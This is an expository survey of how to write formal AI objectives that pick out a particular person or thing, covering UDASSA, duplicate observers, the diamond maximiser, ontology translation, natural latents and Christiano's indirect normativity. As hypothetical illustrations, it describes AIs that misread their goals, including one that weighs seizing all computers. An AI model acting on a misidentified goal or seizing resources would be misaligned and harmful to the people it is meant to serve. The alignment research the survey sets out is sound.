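The sum makes a difference in large universes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a universe has 2⁸⁰ planets, and Ana is drinking her morning coffee on exactly one of them. An index needs 80 bits to pick out that planet. Another universe has laws of the same length but 2¹⁰⁰ planets, and on 2²⁰ of them a woman in exactly the same state is drinking the same coffee. Picking out any one of those planets takes 100 bits, so the larger universe needs 20 more bits under Hutter's rule. In UDASSA, each 100-bit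 address contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the 2²⁰ addresses together contribute 2⁻⁸⁰, the same as the single address in the smaller universe. UDASSA therefore doesn't penalize a larger universe if its number of Anas grows in proportion to its size.

All this assumes that the shortest programs for a person's experience consist of a description of a world followed by the person's location in it. That seems plausible, because our experience is long and detailed and the laws behind it look short. But the universal prior covers every program, including ones that use some of the same bits to encode both the world and the location, and nobody has shown that the shortest programs keep the two separate.

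One reason to choose this rule, according to a forum's glossary entry also titled *UDASSA*, is that its odds against any rival rule have a limit that depends only on the rival's complexity. If a rival way of distributing weight takes 20 bits to write, UDASSA gives every observer-moment at least about a millionth of the weight the rival gives it, and 20 bits of evidence in the rival's favour would make up for that.

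### Why it would pay to live near a landmark

An address can also describe a planet by its properties instead of giving an index number. In the universe with 2⁸⁰ planets, suppose the instruction "sort the planets by age" takes 10 bits. An ordinary planet's address then takes 90 bits, including the 80-bit index, while "the planet nearest the hottest object" might take only 30. Both totals leave out the bits needed to recognise a planet, which are the same for every address. These figures are invented too, but some descriptions of this kind are bound to be much shorter than an index.

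The planet near the landmark then has 2⁶⁰ times the weight of any ordinary planet, a factor of about 10¹⁸. The ordinary planets together still weigh 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻⁹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, about a million times as much as the landmark planet's 2⁻³⁰, so not everyone should expect to live near the landmark. But if Ana's observations rule out every planet except the landmark planet and a thousand ordinary ones, she should be almost certain that she lives near the hottest object in the universe, even though a thousand of the 1,001 women with her observations do not.

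An objective that uses the shortest address of "a planet with people on it" would have a similar bias. The AI would serve the inhabitants of the landmark planet, if there are any, whether or not they built the AI. A civilisation that wanted to be served this way could even make the hottest object itself.

The bias toward observers with short addresses looks stranger when the observers bet. Suppose a machine makes two exact copies of a sleeping patient and leaves one beside a lighthouse, which makes her address 3 bits shorter than the other's. The copies wake in identical windowless rooms. Under UDASSA, each should assign probability 8/9 to being beside the lighthouse. Each should therefore accept a bet that pays $1 if she is there and costs $4 if she isn't, since she expects to gain about 44 cents. But if both accept, one always wins $1 and the other loses $4, so together they lose $3. A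 defender can reply that their joint loss is irrelevant because each copy cares only about her own money. Still, the copy who loses is just as real and has the same evidence, and it is hard to see why a longer address should give her less weight.

One way to avoid this problem is to read the weights as degrees of concern instead of probabilities. An agent that cares eight times as much about the patient beside the lighthouse then makes no factual mistake, since concern is a preference, not a belief. But few people would want an AI to give her medicine first because of where she is.

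We also don't know which observers the bias would favor. The lighthouse shortens an address only if the shortest addresses use large or bright objects, and they might instead use electric charge or a property physicists haven't named. The choice of universal machine can also reverse a 3-bit difference, and as long as the two patients have the same data, nothing they observe can cancel the effect of that choice.

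Short addresses mostly lead to places without observers, such as empty space or the inside of a star. A program that prints Ana's experience must find a brain and extract the right signals from it, which may take a long description in the vocabulary of physics. If simplicity determines who we are, it is puzzling that we are people rather than something physics can describe in a few symbols, such as a single particle. UDASSA can set this puzzle aside by considering only observers, as other theories of self-location do. But someone writing an objective still has to include the description of an observer, which could easily be longer than the 80-bit index.

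### When many Earths fit the description

The people who write an objective do not know Earth's index number, since nobody has a list of all the planets. But they know many facts about Earth, and each fact that is true of half the planets halves the number of candidates. In a universe with 2⁸⁰ planets, 100 independent facts of this kind leave about one chance in a million that any other planet fits. A modest amount of astronomical data would therefore be enough to identify Earth.

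But Hutter points out that in inflationary cosmology the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, and Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, notes that cosmologists discuss the possibility that every observer has multiple copies. If space is infinite and matter varies randomly from region to region, every finite description that fits one region fits infinitely many. (This would not follow if an infinite universe had stars in only one region.) More data about Earth rules out some of the matching regions, but no finite amount rules out all of them.

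The authors could have the objective choose one copy, say the one with the shortest address. This makes the goal definite, and the AI never has to trade one Ana's interests against another's. But the authors have no reason to think that they live near the chosen copy. If they don't, their AI will work for an Ana it can never reach and may neglect the one in the next room. A rule that chooses "the Ana near this computer" avoids this problem, but "this computer" is an indexical, and an AI could know every fact about the universe and still, like Lewis's two gods, be unsure of its own place in it.

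It could also count every copy. Equal weights are the obvious choice for finitely many copies, but they are impossible for infinitely many, because the total would be infinite if each weight were positive and zero if each were zero. UDASSA avoids this problem because its weights always have a finite sum. Suppose we list the copies in some order and encode each copy's number with a standard self-delimiting code, which uses 1 bit for the first copy, 3 bits each for the next two, 5 bits each for the next four, and so on. The first copy then gets half of the total weight, the next two share a quarter, and the next four share an eighth.

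The order of the list can then determine what the AI does. Suppose the copies have been identical until today, and a storm is now heading for the first one only. An AI in any of the copies can't tell which one it is in, so it will give the storm a probability of one half and board up Ana's windows. If the same copy were fourth in the list, the probability would be about 3%, and the AI might leave the windows alone. A physicist would probably prefer to calculate the fraction of copies within some distance that are about to have a storm, and let the distance grow. That treats the copies equally, but the fraction may not settle on a single value, and in some universes it depends on where one starts measuring.

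There may be no need to choose between matching regions. If a region matches ours closely enough, it contains the same AI with the same program and inputs, so each AI takes the same action. When one of them brings its Ana soup, they all do, and every Ana gets her soup whichever of them the objective is about. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, in its 2015 ending, similarly recommends thinking of oneself as all of one's duplicates at once. This works for perfect duplicates with identical futures, but it does not settle the case of the storm, where the copies match so far but will soon differ, or the case of a region that contains an Ana but no AI.

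### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller rejects the idea that someone is really one of the duplicates and merely doesn't know which. His theory, algorithmic idealism, starts with observers and derives the external world. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) presents the latest version of the theory as a debate, with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen as the critic.

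The theory describes a person at a given moment by a "self state", a pattern that includes experiences, memories and much that the person is not aware of. Müller writes, "You are an unembedded pattern". Brains in many places may represent the pattern, but the person is none of those brains in particular. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits x, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1. Each bit has the probability that the universal prior, suitably normalised, assigns it given x. Solomonoff proposed this as a method of prediction, and the theory treats it as a law of nature.

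Müller proves that such an observer may come to see what looks like an external world. In a computable world, which may include randomness, a pointer can follow one string of bits, such as the state of a brain. If the shortest program for how that string behaves has K bits, then with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ the observer's chances converge on those the world gives for the string. This minimum probability is higher for simpler worlds. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller's fuller account, notes that the observer's place in the world must also be simple, because the program has to specify both. The guarantee is also very weak for any particular world. If K were 16,000, about the size Hutter guesses for known physics after compression, the minimum probability would be 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

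The theory is appealing mainly for what it implies about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that random fluctuations assemble out of disordered matter, complete with false memories of an ordinary life. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, so anyone who gives equal weight to every copy of themselves should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain and about to see chaos. Müller replies that the number of copies is irrelevant. In his theory, someone who remembers an orderly world should expect it to stay orderly, because a program that produced an orderly life and then switched to noise at this moment would need extra bits to specify the switch.

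McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self travels from state to state, then when surgeons divide a brain between two bodies, the self goes to one body and leaves the other without one. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and patterns outside space and time lack the physical continuity that would normally do so. Müller answers that the theory needs no selves and treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question, without defining it further. He compares this to quantum theory, whose probabilities physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean. The comparison is limited because physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment in public, which McQueen and Müller acknowledge is not generally possible for this theory's probabilities.

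They also agree that the theory needs to explain how people should form expectations when they know only part of their own self state. Observers in the simplest version also never forget anything, a defect Müller is trying to fix. In a later revision, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls the approach an active research programme and says that the paper's original version described it too strongly.

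Algorithmic idealism would remove the question of which duplicate the AI is, but the AI would still have to find Ana. In Müller's theory, an observer finds a friend by following a different string in the same apparent world, so the AI needs a second pointer, which takes additional bits to specify. It also needs some assurance that what it sees happen to Ana is what Ana experiences. Müller proves that the probabilities for the two nearly agree if Ana's self state is much more complex than the program that describes how it changes. He expects this condition to hold for the people we meet, but not in every exotic case. Where it fails, an AI could see Ana enjoying her soup while the probabilities of what she experiences are quite different.

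## The diamond maximiser and objectives written in the wrong physics

An AI that reached the right room in the right universe would still have to recognise Ana there. This is hard to study because nobody can define a person exactly. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) replaces the person with diamond, which chemists can define in a sentence. He asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and he presents this as an unsolved problem even if the program has more computing power than any real machine could have.

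Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published the problem, defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Such an atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history h is then:

U(h) = Σ (time that c spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms), over all carbon atoms c in h

Each atom's time is what a clock travelling with it would show, so the total does not depend on who measures it. In the simplest version of the problem, the agent is Cartesian and never meets another agent like itself. A diamond also counts wherever it is, so the designers do not need to specify its location. They only have to get the agent to count the right thing.

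### What carbon consists of, and where the model keeps it

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two reasons why this is hard. One is that the objective's authors may not know the true ontology of our universe, where an ontology is the set of basic things and states that a model uses to describe the world. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks might consist of something that nobody has discovered, which Arbital calls an unknown substrate.

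The authors may also not know how the agent represents the world. The agent learns its own model, which might be a program of a billion bits with no labels, so even authors who had the final laws of physics could be unable to find a diamond in it. Labels would not solve the problem of unknown physics, since a model that labelled every atom in English could still be wrong about atoms.

According to Arbital, the way an agent represents the world is likely to cause trouble long before new physics does. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would switch to a better way of describing diamonds whenever it found one. A goal tied to the old description would then no longer refer to anything, even though no one's theory of physics had changed.

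### Attempts to make the agent count diamonds

The obvious starting point is AIXI, modified to maximise diamonds instead of rewards. Arbital uses AIXI-tl, a variant that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. A program that predicts the agent's webcam well presumably contains some representation of the world, but the agent's designers know only what the program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam. The rest of the program can be in any format, and no general rule takes an arbitrary program and returns the number of diamonds in the world it describes.

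So the authors might allow only hypotheses in a format they know. Arbital describes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis their agent considers is a universe of classical atoms, and the agent stores each atom as a number for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is 6, so a diamond atom is a 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The programmers also supply a bridge rule, which turns simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into the bits the agent receives. The agent can then count the diamonds in every universe it can consider.

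Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses has quantum physics as its fundamental physics, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. Adding the computer to a hypothesis takes a fixed number of bits, whereas a hypothesis without it needs more bits for every experiment it fails to explain. The agent concludes that it is looking at a simulation and tries to make diamonds in the universe outside. It gives our diamonds no value because they contain no fundamental carbon atoms.

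Arbital points out that an agent that cannot believe in a universe made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in it but doesn't care what happens there. Authors today would write the objective in terms of quantum fields instead of atoms, but it would fail in the same way if there were a deeper layer of physics.

A looser restriction is what Arbital calls a transparent prior. For example, the agent's hypotheses could be causal networks, which can express a wide range of worlds but still have parts that an objective can refer to, such as "the cause of this picture". The hope is that the simplest accurate network will already contain diamond as a category. If it has a million categories, picking one takes only 20 bits. But the authors can't write those 20 bits in advance, because the agent has not built the list yet and may renumber it at every revision. The simplest network might also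 simulate some other program, in which case the parts that an objective can refer to would be parts of the simulator.

The authors could have the agent search the network for anything that fits a description of carbon, and repeat the search whenever its model changes: six small things of one sort near six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. For this to work, the authors would have to guess well how every future model will represent carbon. Alternatively, the agent could look for whatever causes a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, but Arbital warns that a distant superintelligence could arrange to be the most probable cause of the agent's data.

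If several things match the objective's description, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. The objective then has to identify the programmers. If it defines them as things made of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields may not be able to locate them.

The programmers might have to think about their answer. People who defined carbon before they knew about neutrons never decided whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people as arrangements of brain regions and abilities, we have to decide how much of the arrangement is enough, and that depends on what we value.

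A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example, because nobody would give a real AI its goal by writing down physics. If an AI learns from experience what a programmer is, it can learn in the same way what a programmer is under a new physical theory. This is a good reply for systems that learn the meanings of words from people. But someone who writes a formal objective has to specify that learning process and what would make its result correct. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

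### De Blanc's translation between two models

The goal is an agent that learns about nuclei, decides that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and counts those from then on. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a candidate formula for this in a small class of models, although Arbital later said that nobody had one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) credits de Blanc as the first to define the problem.

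De Blanc's models are machines with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the machine moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state, and the new state determines how likely each observation is. A model with n states consists of an n × n matrix Tˣ for each action x and one matrix A for observations. Column j of Tˣ gives the probability of moving to each state when the agent takes action x in state j.

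Call the old model's matrices T₀ˣ and A₀ and the new model's T₁ˣ and A₁. The authors defined a utility U₀ on the old states, and the agent now believes the new model. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of new state j is then the average utility of its translation:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U₀(i)

A matrix ψ translates in the other direction. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) If the translations are good, the agent can predict what an action does in the new model by a detour through the old one. It translates its state with φ, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. So ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and by the same reasoning φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. Both models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ together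 to minimise:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over columns. It measures how many extra bits it takes, on average, to record outcomes from the first distribution with a code designed for the second. (The printed formula has an extra translation matrix in each observation term, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

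His example is an agent in a corridor. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The best translation that de Blanc's program found is:

| New square | Old square |
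|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new utility is 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere, so the agent still walks to the right end. Most people would consider this the sensible answer.

The translation is imperfect for a step right from the middle square, which leads to new square 4 with certainty. On the detour, the middle square becomes old square 2 with probability 0.503 or old square 3 with probability 0.496, and a step right then leads to old square 3 or 4 respectively. Old square 4 translates back to the right end, while old square 3 translates back to new square 4 with probability 0.715. The detour therefore gives the true outcome a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%, which adds about 1.5 bits to the total. No choice of φ and ψ could bring the total to zero, because the corridors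 have different lengths.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square maps back to itself only 28% of the time, so goals about the middle are less reliably preserved. For example, if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of four squares, its new utility function would assign 1 to square 4 of the new model and about a half to square 3.

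He calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only one class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. His program started from random matrices and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different local optima, so he published the best translation from ten runs. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, or if the models are continuous or use time steps of different sizes.

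The method also depends heavily on the actions and observations that both models share. Without them, it could match the models only by their structure, and Newman's objection to Russell would apply. Even with them, the method cannot always identify the right translation. Suppose that in both models a vault can contain either a diamond or a perfect fake, and the two states look the same and respond identically to every action. Swapping the two states in φ and ψ does not change the quantity, so the agent might translate the diamond as the fake and guard the wrong one.

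### When the basic terms refer to nothing

The old corridor resembled the new one, but a theory can also turn out to be about something that doesn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a principle for both cases and illustrates it with people who value warmth for its own sake, even in places where they will never feel it.

Arbital recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, we by default value Y as we valued X. Suppose people who value heat learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. Instead of despairing that heat is not fundamental, they can reason that their bath water is as warm as ever and that they have just learned what its warmth consists of. It helps to ask what we would have valued if we had grown up knowing the truth.

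Arbital offers this as a recommendation about values, not a theorem. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would someone who cared about moving particles. The argument is meant for people who are still confused and don't want to end up valuing nothing.

Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had concluded that caloric was what made warm rooms good could, on learning that it doesn't exist, switch to valuing the most similar thing that does, which might be electricity. Arbital suggests instead going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and attaching it to what heat really is. In other cases, the earlier feeling may fit more than one real thing. If people had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both.

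A formal agent has no earlier idea of its goal to consult unless its authors provide one. The agent that counts 6s had no concern for diamonds before it had its formula. It is already consistent, so it has no reason to rescue its objective. Its authors would have to write the rule for rescuing into the objective beforehand, including how much of the old theory to keep. For people's explicit moral theories, Arbital lists several reasonable ways to decide how much to keep and does not choose between them.

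### Values that are about things in someone's model

Instead of defining the good themselves, authors could have the AI learn what people value. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the same difficulty then returns, because people's values are about things in their own models of the world. It calls these things latent variables, meaning that people infer them rather than observe them directly. For example, Ana's friends infer from her smile that she is happy. They want her to be happy, and a convincing smile alone would not satisfy them.

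Wentworth models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, whose variables X are mostly latent. The person takes the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(a)], the expected value of u if they do a. This expectation only makes sense within the person's model. An AI meant to help the person has a different model, which may predict the world much better. Wentworth asks which functions of the AI's variables, if any, correspond to the person's X, and what it means for them to correspond. The AI could adopt the person's model, but its predictions would then be poor, and if it keeps its own model, u may have no inputs.

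An AI can easily learn the wrong variable. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice a mass grave, but they mostly notice graves that appear in news photographs, so the AI concludes that people want massacres to stay out of the news.

Some latent variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing. Pärnpuu gives the example of the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister. He treats such goals separately because he thinks "ontology identification" is a name for several different problems, and that a goal whose object does not exist needs different remedies from a model that has only become more detailed.

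*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) describes people who are honest and hard-working because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep their other values and drop only the ghosts, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have reached anyway. They would not trust their own first reaction, so an AI could not determine what they want just by predicting that reaction or by ignoring the ghosts.

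Demski also considers depression. We talk about it as a hidden cause of a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that models each symptom separately might have no variable for depression. Wentworth's approach is to look for the most faithful translation between our model and the AI's. Demski replies that the most faithful translation available may still be bad, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of using it. He would let the people who want help set the standard. They should have reason to believe the AI's estimates follow the truth about depression better than their own do, as they might believe of an outstanding psychiatrist's. We could use this standard to decide when to trust a translation, but we would still need a way to find one.

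### Concepts that every good model has to contain

Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth thinks a concept that captures such a pattern might survive any change of theory, so "tree" is more likely to survive than "ghost". Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this in *Natural Latents*.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

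- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. We can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about a chunk further away.

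If Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable satisfying mediation that Bob could use. Even if Bob has never thought of temperature, his explanation contains enough information to calculate it.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. For any fixed value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, just as two separate coins can match on every toss only if each always lands the same way. So Λ has a single value for each value of Bob's variable.

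The guarantee also fails for any variable of Alice's that satisfies mediation but not redundancy. Bob can choose X₁ as his variable, because X₁ satisfies mediation: once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is what redundancy requires.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If mediation is off by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. From either batch, she can predict the majority side in the other with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority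 side to within about 0.12 bits.

Some pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. If two fair coins agree 90% of the time, no varying quantity can be worked out with certainty both from the first coin alone and from the second alone. Using one of the coins as the latent satisfies mediation, but the other coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible one bit.

Diamond is a better case. Let X₁ and X₂ be two chips from one stone. The chips have the same crystal structure, and once we know what they have in common, examining one adds little to what we know about the other. An AI that has the final laws of physics and predicts the chips as we do must represent that structure in some form, whatever carbon consists of in its model. Specifying diamond by this shared structure deals with an unknown substrate much better than counting 6s does.

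But the chips also share their impurities and their proportion of carbon-14, and a natural latent includes all such shared properties. The authors still have to specify which of its values count as diamond. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. They also assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. The authors can't rely on such agreement if the AI has never treated the chips as separate things.

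### Extending a concept to cases nobody considered

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who founded a company to work on the problem, studies what to do when a concept stops fitting the world. He uses "model splintering" for cases where the features a goal relies on break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new situation. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics. The concept of energy has one clear successor in relativity. Temperature has two successors, the quantity in thermodynamics and the way people feel heat, while the ancient elements air and fire have no real successor in physics.

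Armstrong's group began with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have the word "sad". A reward based on these labels could be about the faces or the text. When the AI discovers that a face's expression and the word written on it can differ, Armstrong wants it to produce several candidates for what the reward was about.

There may be hundreds of candidates. Armstrong describes pictures of two digits, one above the other, that are either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. More pictures without labels can narrow this down. If the AI keeps seeing a 0 above a 1, it learns that each digit can vary as a whole, separately from the other. Armstrong hopes that a good model of the world will do the same for human happiness. Given videos of happy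 people, the simplest interpretation is that the goal is to have such videos, but he believes that interpretations about real happy people come soon after, far ahead of those about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he has not proved this, but if he is right, authors who can rule out the videos need few additional bits to refer to the people.

Armstrong's host, Daniel Filan, objects that a concept can always be extended in perverse ways. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain keeps getting longer, so someone who seems to want a high bank balance might really want a high balance until the chain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. The universal prior similarly gives the reversal less weight, because describing it takes extra bits.

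When several sensible candidates remain, the AI could look for a compromise. Suppose it has 60 coins to spend on heat, and a chilli pepper costs 1 coin and a bundle of firewood 3. If it maximises the number of hot things, it buys 60 peppers and no firewood. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, as Armstrong suggests in passing, it buys 30 peppers and 10 bundles. He calls this a placeholder for a better method, and it does not work for candidates that require opposite things.

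*Implications of automated ontology identification* questions whether there is a right answer for such methods to find. It considers a hypothetical method that learns from yes-or-no answers to easy cases, never wrongly says yes, and always gets at least one harder case right. Its users could add that case to the easy ones and run the method again. If the AI's predictions keep supplying the information the method needs, they could repeat this until the method had settled every case, however strange.

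But people who extend a concept often have several equally tidy ways to do it, and they choose according to their goals. In the post's example, a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, until a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had to decide what to do with the distinction, and no data about the other pilots would have settled the question. A method that settled every case would therefore need information about people's goals, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. The post does not derive a formal contradiction from this.

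The missing information need not be large. If there are ten kinds of borderline diamond and each can be in or out, then 1,024 concepts agree about every ordinary diamond, and choosing one takes at most ten bits. We could choose automatically by taking the concept with the shortest description, but that might be the wrong one. In the discussion below the post, someone imagines a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs are all healthy, but it starves because its mirrored body can't use any food on Earth. A diamond would be as good as before. Mirroring is about as simple an operation as moving or turning, which harm neither the dog nor the diamond, so the robot could not tell from simplicity alone that mirroring would harm the dog.

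Other participants reply that the unclear cases need no answer, because an AI could call them ambiguous and choose plans that keep the diamond clearly intact. This seems a good policy for guarding a single stone. It works less well for a diamond maximiser, which looks for whatever counts as diamond and takes the fewest resources to make, and is therefore likely to end up with a borderline case. The policy also requires the AI to notice that a case is ambiguous. A vet who had never heard of mirrored molecules would have missed the ambiguity and called the dog healthy.

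### From a kind of thing to a particular world

So a formal objective has some chance of identifying a kind of thing, at least when the kind is a strong pattern such as a crystal, but none of these methods is meant to identify a world. De Blanc's two models have the same actions and observations, Alice and Bob already look at the same gas, and Armstrong's labelled pictures come from real cameras. In each case, the connection to our world comes from physical equipment, such as wires and lenses, that the mathematics assumes. Given only a list of world-programs, the same methods would find diamonds in every universe with suitable chemistry, and probably in simulations of those universes too.

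The diamond maximiser can tolerate this to some extent, because any diamond counts towards its objective and it can infer from its observations which universes it might be able to affect. But it still needs a bridge rule to connect its observations to a universe, and in the example with classical atoms the programmers supplied that rule by hand.

An objective about Ana needs more than a description, because a perfect definition of a person would fit billions of people, and a perfect description of Ana would also fit her duplicates. Similarly, "water" could not refer to H₂O rather than Twin Earth's XYZ without a sample. The authors have to add something that belongs to Ana in particular, such as a record of what she did, or use a landmark near her. The proposal QACI uses a landmark when it searches for a long piece of data stored in our world.

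## Christiano's 2012 objective, which specifies a person by a record of behaviour

A long enough record of what Ana read and typed would match almost nobody else, and her friends could copy it into a formula without a theory of what she is made of. Christiano used a record like this to formalise indirect normativity. The forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good I would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The terms "I", "judge" and "reflection" still need mathematical definitions.

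In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, a post on his blog Ordinary Ideas, Christiano (2012) precisely defined a goal for an AI. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. When he introduced the post on the forum LessWrong, under the title *formalizing value extrapolation*, he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. But because the goal was definite, people could now state their objections concretely.

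### From a recording to a number

Suppose Ana volunteers. She spends some time in a closed room with a screen and a keyboard, while instruments record everything that reaches her (the inputs i₁, i₂, and so on) and everything she does (the outputs o₁, o₂, and so on). In simplified notation, the objective defines a hypothetical Ana as:

H = the shortest program that outputs oₜ when given i₁, …, iₜ, for every step t of the record

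It then connects H to an environment T, which is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed. One reader feared that specifying such a computer would be as hard as building a safe AI. The reply was that the textbook definition of a Turing machine would do, or a specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. After the record ends, H and T take turns:

iₜ₊₁ = T(o₁, …, oₜ)

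oₜ₊₁ = H(i₁, …, iₜ₊₁)

Whatever the hypothetical Ana types goes to T, and T's answer appears on her screen. This continues until she enters a final number between 0 and 1, which is the utility U.

Christiano expects her to first use the computer to make herself a very pleasant place to work. She could also create colleagues by copying herself, or by simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them. Together they could think for millions of years about what is good, because U is defined even if nobody runs the computation.

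*Superintelligence 21*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the record as high-resolution data about a real human. Typing alone would provide far too little data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest stand-alone model of Ana's brain takes a billion bits, and that each second of typing adds 5 bits that a crude model of a typist fails to predict. The crude model plus a list of corrections would be shorter than the brain model until Ana had typed for more than six years without a break. If the record stopped earlier, H would be the crude typist, with no corrections for the important questions that came afterwards. A brain scanner could collect a billion bits much sooner.

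Some people worry that a brain is too fragile to specify this way, since a small mistake in a simulation would ruin its behaviour. Christiano has replied that fragility makes specifying it easier, because a slightly wrong model soon behaves differently from the person and the record then rules it out.

### How the number depends on our world

An ordinary utility function scores a history h, but U takes no input. It is a fixed number, like the millionth digit of π, so it may seem that no action could raise it.

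But the people in the computation can work out what the AI does and choose the number accordingly. Christiano had in mind an AI that uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were settling the result of every computation that contains its own decision procedure. Suppose the AI can either build hospitals or seize all the computers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the hypothetical Ana will find our world, see what the AI did, and enter 0.9 for hospitals or 0.1 for seizing computers. Otherwise her number has nothing to do with the AI and averages 0.5. The AI then compares:

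hospitals: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

computers: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

If the chance that she looks were only 1%, hospitals would still score higher, by 0.504 to 0.496. The AI does not need to be confident that she will find our world, as long as nothing else in the computation rewards a different action.

This is why the objective needs no physics. It consists of the record, a way of measuring the length of programs, and the definition of T. The hypothetical Ana does the search for our universe. She remembers living on Earth, so she can run one world-program after another until she recognises ours. She still has to decide what to do about duplicate Earths, but that can wait until she finds them.

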